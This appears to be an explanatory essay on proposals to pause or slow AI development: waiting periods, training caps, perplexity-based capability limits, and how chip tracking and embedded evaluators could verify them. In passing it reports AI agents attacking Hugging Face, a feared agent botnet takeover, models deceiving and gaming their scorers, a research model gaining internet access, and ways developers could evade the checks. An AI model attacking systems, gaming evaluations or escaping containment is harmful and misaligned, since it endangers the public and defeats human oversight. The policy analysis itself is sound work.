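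Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense when people proposed one in 2023. Models then couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive, cheat or hack much, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models show the behaviour that worries people. By September 2026 he thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it for alignment.

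Someone could use the same reasoning to put off a slowdown again, because next year's models will teach researchers more than this year's. Amodei answers that next year's models will also be more dangerous. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He expected the possible damage to keep growing after that.

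Amodei's critics ask why he is doing so little if he believes this. As its first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström calculates that over six generations of models, this would delay humans' loss of control by 84 days, even if nobody made any progress during the waits. Amodei would like a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic hasn't adopted that wait on its own, and Häggström considers it wrong to make the longer wait depend on competitors.

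Lifland and his colleagues used a model to estimate that if every wait lasted 14 days, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Even the longer delays fall well short of the year or two that Amodei says would make such a difference. The estimates don't cover his whole plan, which includes other measures and would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. But they are a fair measure of what Anthropic has so far agreed to do by itself.

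Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks very small, and complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Slowing down is a sensible compromise if good engineering and moderate caution are enough, but Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. On that view, the race to the top spreads practices that won't work, while Anthropic's speed makes its competitors hurry.

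Companies are far more likely to agree to a slower pace than to a halt, an advantage that Häggström's objection leaves out. If they won't halt, a four-week delay is better than none. This argument fails if accepting a short delay makes people less willing to demand a longer one, and nobody has good evidence on whether it does.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view behind most of this debate, which treats AI as something like a separate species. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. If AI is normal in this sense, its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it.

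In a July 2026 lecture, Narayanan said this framework was correct unless some discontinuity occurred, and gave RSI as his example (Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*). He said people should take RSI seriously, though he wasn't very worried about it.

Narayanan went further in a short post that September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research it had automated. He argued that people were conflating handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process, faster progress, and an intelligence explosion, none of which guarantees the next. He noted that AI already writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much better off their customers are. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, leaving humans the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks.

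Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics, welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He thinks full RSI could remove it, and calls full RSI a more important and practical target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of compute a company uses. He therefore agrees with many advocates of a halt about what governments should restrict, but disagrees with them about how near full RSI is and what would follow.

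The weak point in Narayanan's argument is his expectation that the human bottleneck will last. It may, but companies have strong reasons to remove it, and research could become many times faster even if humans still did a small share of the work. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published about six weeks after his post, also provides evidence that automation can speed up progress.

Other sceptics expect rapid progress without an explosion. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development but that friction will waste much of the gain, so progress will look more linear than exponential. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate put the gap at less than a factor of two. Naam also wrote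 in September, before METR's estimate, that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, and a doubled pace is not clearly runaway. He admits he could be wrong, as forecasters of AI progress often have been.

If Naam is right, the argument for a halt loses its most dramatic premise but not all of them, because he still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology.

### Who gains from talk of RSI

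When Amodei called for stricter rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting rules that would lock in its own dominance and of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

The second charge has some merit. Anthropic began presenting itself to investors on 10 November, the day it amended its filing to declare that its threshold for automated research had been met. In the video for investors, which Willison transcribed, one of the company's founders described discoveries that let it train equally good models with less compute. He called them a competitive advantage that rivals would find hard to copy, and said the company believed they could come even faster "as we approach recursive self-improvement". Anthropic was thus offering investors, as a reason to buy shares, the process that Amodei describes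 as a danger in his essays. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and also stresses METR's close ties to the industry.

But a company can profit from a true claim. Anthropic was also obliged to tell investors about serious risks, so the timing of its declaration proves little. Better evidence comes from people with less to gain, who to some extent reach the same conclusions. METR took no payment for its assessment, and its team hadn't expected to find so much acceleration. Hinton and Bengio, who don't work for a frontier developer, helped write the paper by Chan and colleagues that treats full automation as a serious possibility.

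Outsiders have also produced some of the best evidence for doubt. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues and by Epoch AI, agents failed at open-ended research that people might have expected them to manage, given their makers' benchmark scores. The outside evidence supports the companies' claim that AI is speeding up their research, but gives much less support to the idea that AI will soon be able to run that research alone.

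Opponents of a halt have interests too. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post in which Decker argued against stopping, though he says his views are independent. Frontier developers would lose far more from an effective halt than they could gain from frightening people, so marketing does not explain well why some of their own staff ask for limits, though it better explains why a company might prefer limits that keep it ahead of its competitors.

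## What a halt or a speed limit would forbid, and how it could be checked

According to Anthropic, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Any rule to stop or slow AI development must also state what companies may no longer do, and the proposals differ most on this point. ControlAI wants to ban AI systems that improve other AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would cap training. Amodei wants a waiting period, and OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on capability.

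| Proposal | What triggers it | What it forbids | Who decides | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's ban | Governments adopt it | AI systems that improve other AI systems | Governments | The plan covers 20 years |
| MIRI's treaty | Countries join it | Training above a fixed size, and research that would undermine the cap | An international body | Development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe |
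| Amodei's law | A company has a significantly more capable new model | Using that model to improve later ones | A government agency | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer if the agency says so |
| Anthropic's own wait | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | The same | Anthropic | 14 days pass |
| OpenAI's shared limits | A model would exceed an agreed level | Going past that level | Not specified | The developer shows that its safeguards are good enough |

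### A ban on AI that improves AI

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, states its ban as "No AIs improving AIs". Taken literally, this would outlaw much of what AI companies already do. The Olmo 3 team, for example, used AI models to write training examples. Amodei, quoted by Häggström, says AI companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips and to write code for filtering data.

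A supporter of a halt might accept that, since the aim is to stop the process. But a government that wanted to keep the ordinary tools would need a narrower ban, which is hard to write so that it still works. If the law allowed AI suggestions as long as a person approved them, a company could have agents do all the research and pay someone to approve it without review.

The ban could also miss research that needs little computing power. The agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study needed only one GPU to test an alignment method. Agents could look for more efficient training methods in a similar way in an ordinary office, where inspectors of large data centres would not see them.

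This loophole is smaller than it looks, because a better training method is dangerous mainly when someone uses it to train a powerful model, and training one still takes a lot of chips. A ban on AI research by AI would therefore be much stronger if it came with a limit on large training runs.

### A treaty that caps training

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in prohibiting any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10^23. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (AI chips introduced in 2022) would have to submit to monitoring.

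A cluster of sixteen H100s, small enough to escape monitoring, would need about five years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations. This assumes that each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and that a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. The limit is strict. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, or 20 times as many as the treaty would allow.

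A fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, then after three years a developer can do with 10^24 operations what used to take 2.7 × 10^25, which is more than GPT-4 needed. The draft therefore also prohibits research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. As with ControlAI's ban, governments would then have to police research as well as hardware. MIRI accepts that new development methods could make its treaty less effective, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

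### Making a new model wait

Amodei proposes a law that would let a company use a significantly more capable frontier model to enhance later ones only after the 60- to 90-day period ended. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's own 14-day version still allows the new model to do safety and security work.

Häggström's method multiplies the length of a wait by six to estimate the total time gained. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would gain 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days, or up to a year and a half. These figures are upper limits because the method assumes no progress during the waits, but the company's staff would keep working, with help from the previous model.

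The real delay depends on how much the new model would have helped. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days costs

delay = w(1 − 1/s)

For example, if the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, 14 days of work with the old model achieve what would have taken 9.3 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait delays progress by only 4.7 days. Over six generations, that adds up to 28 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add four to six months over the same six generations. The 1.5 is an assumption, but the results are close to those of Lifland and his colleagues' much more detailed model.

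If nobody may use a new model for research until 14 days after its training, then no generation can be shorter than 14 days. Ord proved that progress cannot have an asymptote if generation times never fall below some minimum, so a wait that covered every new model would rule one out. The wait would also slow progress most when generations were shortest. It would add about 15 per cent to a generation that takes three months, but double one that takes two weeks.

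However, the wait would apply only to models that are significantly more capable or that advance the frontier, so a company could make a long series of improvements, each too small to count. It could also keep improving the tools and instructions around an older model.

Nor would a wait prohibit full RSI. Once it was over, the rule itself would allow the model to build its successor without any human help. Amodei, who considers that dangerous, relies on the other parts of his plan to prevent it. Amodei lists five principles for legislation, of which the waiting period is one. The others, as Parekh summarises them, are:

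- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or to use it internally
- testing by the government or licensed third parties, who could block both releases and internal training
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching gains in safety and security

The power to block internal training could prevent a dangerous successor from being built, while a waiting period could only delay its use. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

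Anthropic has gone further than the 14-day wait by postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protection from theft. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic can change any of these measures when it likes, and Parekh reports that Amodei calls them experiments.

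### Limits on how capable a model may be

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people themselves became more capable.

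The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

They do suggest a way to measure capability, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mostly put the resulting intelligence to use. He concludes that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text.

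Perplexity measures this. A language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of a text, and its perplexity is low if it gave high probabilities to the fragments that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing between four equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

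log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct fragment.

Pachocki published this figure for 13 OpenAI models, tested on company code that was not in their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself was falling by about 2 per cent a year and has since fallen by about 14 per cent a year.

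Perplexity has one clear advantage over the amount of computation as a basis for limits. A better algorithm lowers perplexity even if the developer uses no extra chips, so a limit on perplexity would still apply as efficiency improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

It also leaves out what a model learns about solving problems from reinforcement learning, because researchers measure perplexity after pretraining and before that stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

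In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That shift could make a limit harmful, because reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, including models that learn to tailor their output to whatever scores them.

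Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, also think a developer could game perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they note that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Suppose one fragment in a thousand contains a Z, and a developer trains its model to assign each of those a probability of e^−100. The model's log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1, enough to hide more than seven months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace, but it would still do almost everything as well as before. An inspector who looked at individual fragments would spot this immediately, but a developer could spread the errors more subtly.

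Larsen and his co-authors still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down. They consider it harder to game than a rule that only requires a convincing safety argument. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best ones overall, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably have a smaller effect, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

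Companies would also need a common test. OpenAI used its own code as the test, which it can hardly share with competitors, and a public text might already be in the models' training data. An independent body could keep a secret collection of texts and measure every company's models on it, but it would need access to the models before release and to the versions that existed before reinforcement learning.

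### When Anthropic would join a pause

All these limits would slow the companies that follow them, so each company wants to know what the others are doing. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

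This commits Anthropic to very little for now, because nobody has built the systems needed for such checks. Anthropic said it would help develop them. It could pause alone immediately, but it thinks that would only change which company leads.

Anthropic considers compliance harder to check here than in most arms control, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A silo has only one use and satellites can photograph its construction, whereas a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, and the same chips can do either. The temptation to cheat would also be very strong, because a company or country that secretly continued development could take the lead.

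There are precedents for checking such an agreement. Anthropic mentions the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. But it notes that the infrastructure and trust behind such arrangements took decades to build.

### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

The comparison with silos is partly misleading, because the largest training runs need buildings that are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 advanced chips draws more than 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs power lines and cooling on that scale. Inspectors could fairly easily locate such a site, but it would be much harder to establish what its chips were doing.

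Checks could start with the supply of chips. A handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones, so a register could record each chip when it left the factory and track who owned it. Inspectors could then visit data centres and compare serial numbers with the register. If 20,000 chips were missing, someone might have a hidden data centre. But a register started today would have gaps, because companies have already sold millions of chips and smugglers have moved some across borders.

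Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check how the operator uses them. One method is for the operator to log all the work the chips do and for inspectors to re-run a random sample of it on trusted machines to see whether the results match. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false entry 95 per cent of the time. The method works only if the log covers every chip and re-running a false entry gives a different result from the one logged. The operator would also want to keep its model secret, so the trusted machines would have to report whether the results match without revealing anything else.

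*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check such rules. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The main reason to combine them is that a cheat would have to defeat all six. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent. The report covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips, so it offers little help against small experiments.

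Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about what is possible now. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they conclude that countries could verify many agreements with existing or slightly modified hardware and ordinary inspections, even assuming that governments will try hard to cheat. But countries would have to invest and prepare in advance. If they waited until the threshold was close, they might be unable to check compliance with a treaty even if they were ready to sign one.

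### Evaluators inside the companies

Monitoring chips reveals little about why a company is running a program, so checking some rules requires inspectors who can read the company's records and talk to its staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

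Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and has since begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators will come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They will also monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute.

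Such evaluators could notice things that chip inspections would miss, such as a team that had stopped reviewing its agents' work. But they can inspect only the projects they know about, and a company could run a secret one elsewhere. Chip records would help detect a secret project, because it would need hardware.

Rivals such as China and the United States are unlikely to let each other's evaluators work in their best laboratories, because an inspector who can confirm that a company is following the rules can also learn how it trains its models. Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments last among his three steps and admits that checking compliance would be difficult. An agreement between such countries would probably have to rely more on monitoring chips and less on inspectors.

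### Why it is harder to check how companies use AI

A cap on the size of training runs is the easiest of these rules to verify. A large run keeps thousands of chips busy on one job for weeks or months, and an inspector can compare its size with the limit in a treaty. A limit on using AI for research, such as ControlAI's ban or Amodei's wait, is harder to verify because inspectors would have no such run to look for and no such number to check.

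An agent reads and writes text when it does research, just as it does for a customer, so the chips do the same kind of work in both cases. An inspector would have to read what the agent wrote and decide what it was for, which may not be obvious. Code that makes a model cheaper to run could be for customers, but it also lets the company run more research agents. Safety work, which Anthropic's rule allows, can also produce better training methods.

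Inspectors would also have far too many records to read, since OpenAI's research agents already run for about three times as many hours as its researchers work. Inspectors could use AI systems to search the records, but they would then have to trust those systems.

The results can also leave no trace of where they came from. An AI system might suggest a better training method in a few sentences, which a researcher could remember and type out the next day. The company's records would show a person writing ordinary code. A forbidden training run, by contrast, leaves behind a model that took months of chip time to produce.

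Amodei's waiting period would be easier to check than a general ban, because it concerns one model and a known date. The company could block its research staff and their agents from using the new model until the wait was over, and an evaluator could confirm the block from the access records. The exemption for safety and security work complicates this, because some staff would need access from the first day and the evaluator would have to monitor how they used it. Someone would also have to judge whether the model was capable enough for the rule to apply, and the company would have a reason to say it wasn't.

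A government could use rules that are easy to check to help enforce rules that are harder to check. If developers needed permission to start a large training run, a forbidden discovery would be worth less to them, and they would have to explain to an examiner how they arrived at the new model's design.

### What companies have done so far

OpenAI has shown that a frontier developer can stop at short notice. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Altman and Brockman say the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, its frontier training now has no live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers around that training. When someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a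 job's model output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI's pause was a response to an accident, with a clear trigger and a fault that engineers could fix. A halt before the threshold would not depend on either, and might last for years. OpenAI also chose for itself when to stop and when to start again, whereas competitors who were supposed to stop at the same time would want somebody else to confirm both the stop and the restart.

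The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might in time provide outsiders who could do that. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

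The commitments are voluntary, and none of these deadlines requires a company to limit its models' capabilities, delay a new model or stop training. If an auditor found that a company's agents were building its next model with almost no supervision, the company could continue and still meet every deadline. Under the law Amodei proposes, a government tester could block the training.
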